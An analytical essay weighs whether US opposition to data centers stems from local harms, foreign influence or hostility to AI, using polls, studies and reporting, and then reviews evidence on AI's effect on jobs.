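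For such a homeowner, the increase in electricity bills would be much smaller than the tax saving. JLARC estimated that growing demand, mostly from data centers, could add $7 to $23 a month to a typical household's bill by 2030, and $14 to $37 by 2040. It found that data centers were still paying the full cost of their service in 2024, but it did not expect that to last. UCLA IoES's *Introducing POWERLESS* projects a much larger increase, with a Virginia household's monthly bill rising from about $160 to $309 by 2035, but it doesn't show how much of that increase data centers would cause. Even at the top of JLARC's range for 2030, the homeowner would pay $276 more a year for electricity, about a ninth of the tax saving.

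Yet Loudoun has turned against further building. In March 2025 its supervisors voted 7–2 to end automatic approval of data centers on land zoned for them, though projects already in the pipeline could go ahead. By October 2026 the county was "hitting the pause button", according to MATR's *‘We’ve been screwed’* (2026), which reposted a USA Today report. Every property owner gets the tax cut, but the data centers' neighbors bear the noise and lost views. Another data center is worth less to a county that already has 250 of them and good schools. The county also now depends on the industry, and Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) describes it as facing a future in which the revenue stops pouring in.

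Other Virginians get a worse deal. Households elsewhere in the same utility's territory pay the higher electricity rates without Loudoun's tax cut. The state also exempted data centers from about $2.7 billion in sales tax over ten years, and JLARC found that each dollar exempted brought back only about 48 cents in other state revenue. Not every county can expect to copy Loudoun, because some, JLARC notes, have greatly reduced their taxes on computer equipment to attract developers.

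Loudoun is good evidence that data centers harm nearby residents, but it doesn't show whether Cuban is right about people's motives. The share of Virginians who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. Over those years the state got many more data centers, and people heard a lot more about AI. Either could explain the change, so polls in which people give their reasons are a better test.

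### The case that the public is wrong

President Trump has argued that communities are turning down a great deal of money by opposing data centers. About nine weeks before the November elections, he wrote that the only reason not to want them is a wish "to end up being backwards and poor", and warned people against killing "the Golden Goose", according to Axios' *Let data reign*. He had already told his former lawyer Michael Cohen in an interview that the centers bring "tremendous amounts of jobs and money", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"*.

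He is right that the money can be substantial. The investor Gavin Baker, whose defense of data centers the head of Nvidia shared on X, gives the example of Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base. Townhall (2026) relays a projection that Stratos would bring Box Elder County $30 million a year at first and more than $100 million when complete, nearly tripling the county's revenue. But the project has not been built, and O'Leary has since shrunk it. Trump's promise of jobs holds for construction but not for the decades afterward. Loudoun, one of the richest counties in the country, is limiting data centers with little risk of becoming backwards or poor. Still, it accepted them for many years before limiting them, so tax revenue may secure a county's consent for a long time.

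Trump also told Cohen that data centers are not taking power from the grid because they are building their own plants. Some are building plants, but others will draw on the grid, as Axios noted. PJM's auction prices show that this already affects other customers.

The industry's defenders have a stronger case on water. JLARC called current use in Virginia sustainable. It found that about 83% of data centers there use no more water than a large office building, and that the industry accounts for less than 0.5% of the state's withdrawals. In the Washington Examiner's *AI data center backlash is aimed at the wrong target* (2026), Ron Yokubaitis, who co-founded a data center company, writes that all US data centers used between 200 million and 580 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, while California's almond orchards use 4 to 5 billion. Townhall repeats a claim that the panic over water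 grew out of a statistic about a data center in Chile that was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that data centers are draining the country's water, but they are less useful to a town deciding whether to share its wells with one in a dry summer. That decision depends on the local supply and the cooling system, since designs that recirculate water need much less of it than those that evaporate it. Yokubaitis says that when he owned data centers in Austin, the city refused to let him use recycled water. If so, local government made the problem worse, but residents also have a reason to ask how a new project will cool its machines.

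Yokubaitis adds that many data centers can cut their electricity use almost instantly when the grid is under strain. This could be valuable because a grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hours. But data centers that can cut back have not necessarily promised to do so, and their owners lose money whenever expensive chips sit idle. The public could rely on the benefit only if a contract or a regulator required the cuts.

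The argument about competition with China concerns the whole country, so it is hard to apply to a zoning vote. Trump told Cohen that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot", while Rogelberg cites Stanford's finding that Chinese models have been closing the gap. A narrow lead would make new capacity more urgent, but it wouldn't explain why a particular county should host it or why the developer couldn't put the generators farther from homes.

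### The claim that China is behind the opposition

On 11 May 2026, O'Leary told Fox News that he had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government against Stratos. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. He later called China's role in turning Americans against data centers "an irrefutable fact". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum also blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the opposition.

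Michigan Public, which carried NPR's investigation, reported that the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. That is too little to include the millions of dollars O'Leary had alleged. On 25 June, the day of Cuban's post, O'Leary said he had no evidence tying the groups to China. Fox apologized the next day. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* describes the defamation suit that followed, which O'Leary and Fox both say they will fight.

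A better-documented claim is that foreign donors have paid for the campaign. The American Energy Institute, a think tank, reported that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from abroad. Masley went through the report in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found that the donors were wealthy Europeans and their foundations, mostly concerned about the climate. They gave most of the money for the groups' general work, over ten years or more and largely before the building boom. He accepts that some fringe American groups linked to a pro-Chinese network have taken up the issue, but thinks they would be fighting data centers anyway.

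There was also at least one real Chinese operation. In June, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) disclosed that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons about data centers pushing up household bills. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that the company saw no sign the operators had influenced it.

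In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*. Of these, 200, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". X did not say how many people had seen the posts.

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. The hashtag may have missed some of the network, but nothing X published suggests that the rest drew more engagement. X's announcement had 3.2 million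 views. Opposition to new local data centers rose 12 percentage points between early spring and August, months after the posts Linvill found had stopped.

Many of the bots' posts linked to genuine news about PJM's auctions, and PJM's monitor also says, as the bots did, that data centers have raised the cost. An American who believed those posts would have been deceived about who wrote them but not about the auctions.

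Some foreign pages have larger audiences. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, that has 44,000 followers and repeatedly warns that data centers will harm the state. Nobody has shown that the page works for a government or that it changed anyone's mind. DiResta, who has studied such networks for years, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She and her colleagues analyzed six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US elections and found that 84% of the networks' tweets had no likes.

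Linvill can't rule out that China is quietly paying influencers. But to show an effect on opinion, someone would have to find Americans who saw the foreign material and became more hostile than similar people who hadn't seen it. No one has produced that evidence, and Governor Abbott said he changed course because of his constituents, not China.

Masley offers a more plausible version of the misinformation view, one that does not depend on China. He thinks clumsy reporting in established American newspapers produced many of the most popular talking points, and that social media then spread them because they were shocking. This could explain why people fear the effects on water more than the evidence warrants. It explains complaints about noise much less well, because people can hear the noise for themselves.

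### Better terms or better information

If the trouble is local harm, a company should change the project. It could keep generators away from homes, install cooling that recirculates water and publish its plans before officials vote. In Virginia, rules approved in November 2025 require the largest electricity users to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity, even if they use less. This protects other customers from higher bills if a data center stands half empty, but it doesn't stop high demand from raising wholesale prices. In March 2026, large technology companies also promised the White House that they would pay for the power infrastructure they need, but Latitude Media notes that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

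If the public is misinformed, a company should spend its money on explanation instead. Build American AI, an advocacy group, has $50 million to defend data centers in key states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Accurate figures on water and tax revenue would probably help in some places, but an honest campaign would also have to admit that the permanent jobs are few and that bills may rise. Baker partly does this in his defense of data centers. He says new projects should have to use water-saving cooling and pay, through special electricity rates, for the power plants and grid capacity they need, which would improve the terms of the projects as well as the argument for them.

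O'Leary called the demands of Utah's senate president, J. Stuart Adams, "outrageous", but days later he agreed to cut the land he would develop by 75% and the total site by about half. "I have no choice," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Kevin O’Leary Said Demands to Shrink His Utah Data Center Were ‘Outrageous.’*

Neither approach would send money to the people Cuban was most concerned about. A developer who believes that residents object only to the noise has no reason to fund a clinic in a distant city that has lost its call centers, or to ask Hollywood's unions what they want.

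## Whether opposition to data centers is really opposition to AI

Cuban's proxy claim and the local-harm view predict different survey results. If people oppose data centers because they hate AI or the fortunes it creates, many should say so when pollsters ask why. They should object to a data center two states away almost as much as to one down the road, because both run the same AI. They should also dislike a data center more than other buildings that make as much noise and use as much water.

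If people oppose data centers because of local harm, they should mostly talk about water, electricity bills and noise. They should also object more to nearby sites than to distant ones, and rate data centers about the same as factories and power plants with similar drawbacks. Distance is an imperfect test, though, because a data center can raise electricity bills for people a hundred miles away.

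### The reasons people give

Opponents mostly give local and environmental reasons. In March 2026 Gallup telephoned 1,000 American adults, and 71% opposed building data centers for AI in their area. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. The next month Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and 16% mentioned pollution.

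AI came up much less often. According to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, 14% of opponents mentioned disliking or distrusting AI, and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers. Some people may have given both answers, so between 14% and 26% of opponents, or 10% to 18% of all adults, gave at least one. If all of them stopped objecting, opposition would fall from 71% to between 53% and 61%, which is still a majority.

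But 52% of the people who told Gallup they don't worry about the environment also opposed a local data center, so environmental worry can't be the whole explanation.

People who speak at public meetings give similar reasons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments on data centers were negative, with water and power as the main worries. People who are content with a project rarely attend hearings, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of what residents as a whole think. The stated reasons are also biased, because a zoning board has little power over AI. A resident who hates AI and wants to block a data center will probably talk about water instead.

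Reddit users don't have to persuade a zoning board, so they can openly object to AI itself. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, most of them from 2025 and January 2026, and used a language model to label each one as for, against or neither. They grouped the 243 opposing posts by argument. The largest group, at 43%, was about scarce water and electricity. Another 34% were about secrecy and the way officials approve projects. Political calls for a halt, such as Bernie Sanders's, made up 13%, and 8% asked who profits and who pays. There was no separate group about AI itself.

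The labeling rules weaken this evidence. The researchers told the model to count as opposition any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health. Someone who wanted a data center but worried about its water use could therefore be counted as an opponent, which would inflate the share of opponents who care about water. The researchers also sorted the model's short explanations of its labels rather than the posts themselves, and a model told to look for resource worries may well mention them more than the posts did. The model also mislabeled some posts as favorable, which is partly why the researchers kept only 12 of the 96 posts with that label when they looked for themes.

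Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users don't represent the affected communities, and some of the posts were about Canada. They searched for phrases like "data center" and "server farm", so they would have missed complaints about AI in general. Still, the study found that the posts with the most votes and comments were about a few news stories, including Sanders's call for a pause, while the arguments about water and power were scattered through many less popular threads. Judging the opposition by its most popular posts would therefore make it seem more political than it is.

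The reasons people give can also hide how much AI matters to them. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed about 3,200 adults for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). When it asked opponents why they objected, their most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". When it listed five possible influences and asked how much each had mattered, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had, including AI development. The first question probably understates the role of AI because people stop after the first answer that comes to mind, while the second probably overstates it because few people will say that something on a pollster's list didn't matter to them.

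Concerns about water and concerns about AI also overlap. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. A person with that worry who opposes a data center could truthfully give either "water" or "AI" as the reason. Abdul El-Sayed, a congressional candidate in Michigan, combined the two when he complained of a buzzing warehouse that threatens the water table so that someone else can ask ChatGPT "meaningless questions". Whether people object to heavy water use can depend on what the water is for, since hospitals also use a lot of it and few people think it is wasted.

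Survey answers can also overstate concern about AI. A homeowner who mainly fears for the value of the house may cite AI's threat to workers instead, because it sounds less selfish. So the 14% to 26% in Gallup's survey could be too high, though I think it's more likely to be too low.

### How close opponents live

In May 2026 the consulting firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* presented this as a sign that data centers have become a target for anger about AI. Milltown advises leading AI labs, which have some interest in showing that their opponents are not people bothered by a data center near their home.

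The finding that 8% of opponents knew of a data center near them means very little without the same figure for other voters. In this survey, 34% of voters opposed a data center near their home. If 2% of the other voters knew of one nearby, about two thirds of the people who knew of one would be opponents, roughly double the rate in the whole sample, and living near one would look like a powerful cause of opposition. If the figure for other voters were 20%, only about 17% of the people who knew of one would be opponents, and people living near one would seem unusually accepting of them. If it were also 8%, the opposition rate would be 34% whether or not people knew of one nearby.

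The question also measured what people knew, since many who live near a data center presumably don't know it is there. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counted more than 3,000 operating data centers, and ConstructConnect's *Data Centers Headed to Rural America* gives Pew's estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. People can also object to getting a data center without already living beside one, just as most people who would fight a landfill have never lived next to one.

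Pew's comparison is more useful because it includes people on both sides. Pew found that people who live within five miles of a data center have broadly similar views of its effects on jobs, energy and the environment to those who live farther away. This is only weak evidence against the local-harm view, because a data center's hum is unlikely to carry five miles. If people were spread evenly around a data center, only 1% of those within five miles would live within half a mile, so a few furious neighbors would barely change the average. Many existing data centers are also smaller and older than the ones developers now propose.

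A better test asks the same people about sites at different distances. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) did this with 2,702 registered voters in April. Fewer than four in ten supported building data centers anywhere in the country, and support fell further when the question was about their own community or property near their home. That drop is consistent with concern about local harm. But the low support for building them anywhere suggests another reason for opposition, since voters wouldn't hear the noise from a data center in another state. The reason could be hostility to AI or worry about electricity and the climate.

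### Data centers compared with other unwelcome buildings

Researchers at Harvard and the University of Virginia compared data centers with other large projects and drew nearly opposite conclusions. The Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere designed a survey of 1,000 Americans, which the polling firm YouGov ran in November 2025. It asked whether they would support or oppose a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and an e-commerce warehouse in their area. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) converts the answers to a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support. Data centers scored 0.51, close to neutral, compared with 0.61 for warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants.

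About 40% of respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed it, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. Two thirds expected higher electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two thirds expected long-term jobs. Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects.

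He then found that people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap shrank by about half once he accounted for their other beliefs. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured.

This supports the local-harm view less than it seems to, because "quality of life" nearly restates the opinion it is supposed to explain. Someone who hates AI and doesn't want a data center nearby will naturally say that the center would make life there worse. A statistical link between the two answers can't show which came first. Ansolabehere's list of effects also left out AI, so dislike of AI could only appear through one of the other answers.

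*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole 2026) describes the Virginia study, a survey experiment that randomly assigned each of 809 adults to consider one facility within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Because nobody saw more than one, the answers couldn't depend on comparisons between them. In Harvard's survey, by contrast, comparison with a petrochemical plant may have made the data center look mild.

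People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and they opposed the data center more than the nuclear plant. Each facility had only about 200 respondents, so a difference of less than about ten percentage points between two of them could easily be chance. But Gallup also found more opposition to data centers than to nuclear plants, by 18 points.

People expected data centers to benefit their town less than any of the other facilities, but to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. When people wrote down their thoughts, one in three of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those considering a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical. The 18-point difference in mentions is too large to be due to chance. People also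 rated data center developers as the most likely to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities on their merits, but are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large" when they consider a data center. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Random assignment shows that the type of building changed people's answers, but a data center differs from a warehouse in its water use, electricity use and jobs as well as its connection to AI, and the experiment didn't separate these differences. A town that expects few jobs and sees the benefits go elsewhere also has an ordinary reason to say no. Cole acknowledges this by comparing the pattern to NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), local resistance to projects that mostly help other people.

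The distrust of data center developers is better evidence for Cuban, since people trusted warehouse builders more, even though those builders may also be working for very rich technology companies. But people may distrust data center developers because of the nondisclosure agreements and the small number of jobs, without thinking much about AI.

The two studies' results are fairly compatible. The warehouse was the only comparison they shared, and people in both studies preferred it to a data center. They preferred a data center to a petrochemical plant in the Harvard study and to a landfill in the Virginia study. In August 2026, the polling firm Public First ran a survey on ten kinds of local development for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* ranks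 data centers last, with 26% in support and 46% opposed, compared with 44% and 23% for a warehouse.

The local-harm view is harder to reconcile with attitudes toward power plants. A Washington Examiner column cites a Heatmap Pro poll in which Americans were more willing to live near a coal plant than an AI data center. Noise and pollution alone don't easily explain that preference, since coal plants also use a lot of water and their smoke is much worse for the neighbors. But a power plant adds to the electricity supply while a data center draws from it, so a person who cares only about bills could also prefer the coal plant.

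### Whether opinion changed or the questions did

Harvard found 32% opposed to data centers in November 2025, and Gallup found 71% opposed four months later. Some of the difference comes from the questions. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology used YouGov, as Harvard had a month earlier, but asked about "AI data centers". *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that more than 60% were opposed. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a month.

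The word "AI" may explain the difference between the survey results, which would support Cuban's argument. But some surveys also make it easier than others to avoid taking a side. About 28% of Harvard's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center, compared with hardly any of Gallup's. The last column of the table excludes these respondents.

| Survey | Date | Did the question mention AI? | Opposed | Opposed, among those who took a side |
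|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salata Institute | November 2025 | No | 32% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) | February–March 2026 | No | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | Yes | 71% | about 73% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | No | 34% | 47% |
| National Security Institute | June 2026 | Yes | 65% | at least 76% |
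| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | No | 61% | 81% |

In March, Gallup found opposition 22 points higher than Annenberg did, but the gap almost disappears among people who took a side. Neutral answers don't explain the difference between Harvard and Caltech, because opposition in Harvard's survey would have reached only 60% even if every neutral respondent had been opposed. Milltown's result is low for its date whether or not neutral respondents are counted. Mentioning AI may affect opposition, but these polls don't show that it reliably does.

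Opinion has also clearly changed, since pollsters got different answers when they repeated the same question. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose 12 points in about four months. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that between January and August, the share of Americans who called data centers mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who called them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes a Heatmap Pro poll in which 75% of registered voters opposed a nearby data center by mid-August. In October, Cawley's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) covered a poll that put opposition at nearly two thirds.

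So Ansolabehere may have been right about November 2025, but those findings may not apply to late 2026. Nearly two thirds of respondents in that survey expected a data center to bring long-term jobs. The Virginia experiment suggests that this expectation was much less prominent a year later, though people are less likely to mention an idea unprompted than to agree with it when asked.

### People who like AI and oppose data centers

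Annenberg's surveys provide the best evidence against a simple version of the claim that opposition to data centers is a proxy for opposition to AI. While opposition to data centers rose 12 points, views of AI didn't get worse. In the spring, 42% expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 39% in the summer, a difference small enough to be chance. If dislike of AI drove the new opposition to data centers, that dislike should have grown too.

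Cuban could reply that people may have been angry about AI for years before a data center proposal in their county gave them a target. That would explain why the two trends diverged, but if he were right, people who like AI should still be less opposed to data centers than people who don't.

Annenberg's comparison of users and nonusers suggests that people who are pessimistic about AI are not much more likely to oppose data centers. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% of nonusers and 60% of frequent users.

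This is strong evidence against the idea that opponents simply hate AI. It is weaker evidence against Cuban's point about wealth, because someone can use ChatGPT every day and still resent the people getting rich from it. Frequent users may also fear for their jobs. Directly comparing opposition to data centers among people who resent AI fortunes and people who don't would provide much better evidence than either of these guesses.

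In February, Echelon Insights asked 1,002 likely voters whether they would support a data center in their community, and then whether they would be *more or less likely* to support one that trains AI models. Davis's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* reports that support drops from 49% to 24% among Republicans and from 23% to 13% among Democrats, which would seem to show that AI matters a great deal. But the two sets of figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other, because a Republican who supported the project either way could reasonably answer "neither" to the second question and no longer be counted as a supporter. The column also had funding from Stack Infrastructure, a data center company.

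*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 57% of likely voters opposed a data center with no AI-specific rules, while 38% opposed one with safety guardrails. Safety rules for AI models don't reduce a data center's noise, so this is decent evidence that some opponents are concerned about AI itself. But the phrase "no AI-specific rules" may have alarmed people who hadn't been thinking about rules. Echelon also found majority support in most groups when developers promised to pay for their electricity or save water, so people may just respond well to a project that comes with promises.

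### How much of the proxy claim survives

Cuban was wrong that the fight "has nothing to do with data centers", because hatred of AI doesn't explain all of the opposition. Opponents talk mainly about water, energy and the places where they live. Support falls as the site gets closer, and people who use AI frequently are almost as opposed as people who never use it.

Distrust of AI and its makers probably does add to the opposition and make local drawbacks harder to accept. That would help explain why many people would rather have a coal plant than a data center, why so few want data centers built even in other states, and why safety rules change some minds. No survey shows how large the effect is. There is hardly any direct evidence for the claim about concentrated wealth, since pollsters have mostly asked about water and bills.

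Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that the backlash mixes at least six grievances, each needing a different remedy. He puts particular weight on the lack of jobs and on people's doubts about what AI is worth to them. This fits the surveys better than explaining the opposition as only about AI or only about local effects. Someone may tolerate a hum from a hospital but not from a data center that runs a chatbot. That person objects to both the noise and AI, and a company could win them over by reducing the noise or by making AI more useful to them.

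A larger survey experiment could measure these causes separately. Participants would all read about a building with the same size, water use, electricity use, jobs and taxes. Researchers would randomly vary whether it trains AI models or stores hospital records, whether a billionaire's company or a teachers' pension fund owns it, and whether neighbors can hear it. With about 3,100 people, roughly the size of Virginia's June survey, the study would usually detect a five-percentage-point difference from any one of these changes. Cuban would be mostly right if switching from AI to hospital records reduced opposition much more than removing the noise did, and he would be right about wealth if the owner mattered most.

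Even that would only measure how people respond to a hypothetical proposal. Researchers could also follow real projects and interview residents before and after a developer moves its generators or changes its cooling system. If most opponents still objected once the nuisance was gone, it would be much harder to argue that they had objected because of it.

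## Whether workers have reason to fear for their jobs

Cuban told AI companies to visit the towns and cities that AI will disrupt, so he expects some places to lose jobs. But in July he spoke about companies hiring thousands of people to get AI working, which suggests that he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Both expectations could be right, because the new jobs may go to different people in different places.

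Through early December 2026, American employment data showed neither mass job losses nor a clear net gain from AI. The best evidence of harm is that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI can do.

### How AI adds and removes jobs

AI removes jobs when it takes over tasks that people used to do, which economists call displacement. It adds jobs when it makes something cheaper, because customers then buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. It also creates tasks that nobody did before, such as checking an AI system's work. The change in total employment is

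*jobs from new tasks + jobs from higher demand − jobs displaced.*

Suppose AI displaces 90 of a country's 1,000 workers. Lower prices lead customers to buy more, which creates 50 jobs, and another 45 people find work installing and supervising AI. The country has a net gain of five jobs. If only 25 people found such work, the country would lose 15 jobs. Even if the country gains jobs, some of the 90 may lack the skills for the new ones or live too far away, and the new jobs may take years to appear.

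The effect on pay depends on which part of a job the technology takes over. In a June interview with Goldman Sachs, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson gave the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the most skilled part of their work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so the number of drivers rose and wages fell. Spell checkers took over the easy part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the work that remained, but they earned more.

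### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of the labor force, or about 15 million people. He assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15% once businesses have fully adopted it, and that productivity gains will displace workers at about the same rate as in the past. His estimate implies that each 1% gain in productivity displaces about 0.6% of workers.

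The second assumption matters a great deal. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman forecast that used the same 15% productivity gain but put job displacement at only 6–7%. Goldman raised that estimate to 9% in June, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*.

Briggs thinks the loss will be temporary because the American economy replaces jobs quickly. It creates about 30 million a year and destroys about 29 million. If AI displaces 15 million people evenly over ten years, employers could absorb the 1.5 million displaced each year by creating jobs 5% faster. Briggs also says that new kinds of work created by technology have accounted for about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. He expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point in any year. eWeek's *Goldman Sachs* describes an earlier finding by the bank that unemployment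 caused by new technology has usually faded within about two years.

This calculation depends on jobs being lost slowly. Briggs says the bigger question is whether job creation will speed up in time, and he told Goldman Sachs in a separate interview that the effects would be "much larger" if companies adopted AI early in the decade. The calculation also treats jobs as interchangeable, so a new nursing job in Phoenix offsets a lost claims-processing job in Ohio.

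Daron Acemoglu, whom the bank also interviewed, doesn't accept that history guarantees enough new jobs. He says the economy created more jobs than it destroyed in the 1950s and 1960s, but has mostly destroyed more than it created since the late 1970s. The share of men without a college degree who have jobs has dropped considerably since then. Acemoglu thinks AI could similarly reduce employment among office workers, and expects a net loss of less than 2% to 4% of jobs within five years. He considers customer service and back-office staff the most vulnerable, and puts their number at eight or nine million.

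Acemoglu's choice of period seems more useful than Briggs's 80-year average, which includes two decades of unusually strong job creation. But neither economist forecasts that anything close to half of white-collar jobs will disappear within a few years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use ADP records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compare employment in more and less exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

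*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports in its summary of the August revision that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. About half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer of them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

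The pattern is reasonably consistent with AI being a cause. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and when they accounted for remote work and higher interest rates.

However, the gap shrank when Brynjolfsson and his coauthors allowed for education, and some of it appeared before people widely used generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

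*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. With additional controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was much more capable and more companies were using it. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

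French researchers have found something similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations after the end of 2022, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. Contract terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI heavily and other companies. Interest rates also rose in France during this period, so the French results don't rule them out as an explanation.

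Unemployment figures for new graduates are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It compares summers because unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly in any of these comparisons, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

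The survey's main weakness is that it reaches few recent graduates in any month, so it could easily miss a moderate increase. It also counts as employed a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café. That may be why the two studies appear to disagree. If employers turn young people away from exposed occupations and those young people take other work, the payroll gap will grow without any rise in unemployment. The 10% growth in less exposed occupations is consistent with this.

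A young person who never gets a first office job can still earn a wage in a café, but may miss the training that leads to a better job. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found rising employment among experienced workers whose occupations rely on knowledge gained through practice. If employers stop hiring beginners, they may eventually have fewer experienced people to choose from.

### Unemployment and layoffs

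The national unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The bureau surveys about 60,000 households to calculate the rate and about 119,000 businesses and government agencies to count jobs. Professional and business services, a category with many office jobs, had added 269,000 jobs in a year, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement.

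November was worse. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, though the unemployment rate fell to 4%. The bureau treats a monthly change smaller than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant, so November's small loss could have been a gain. The slow hiring of the previous year is a better reason for concern. Employers added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month in the 12 months before October, and slow hiring hurts people who don't yet have a job the most.

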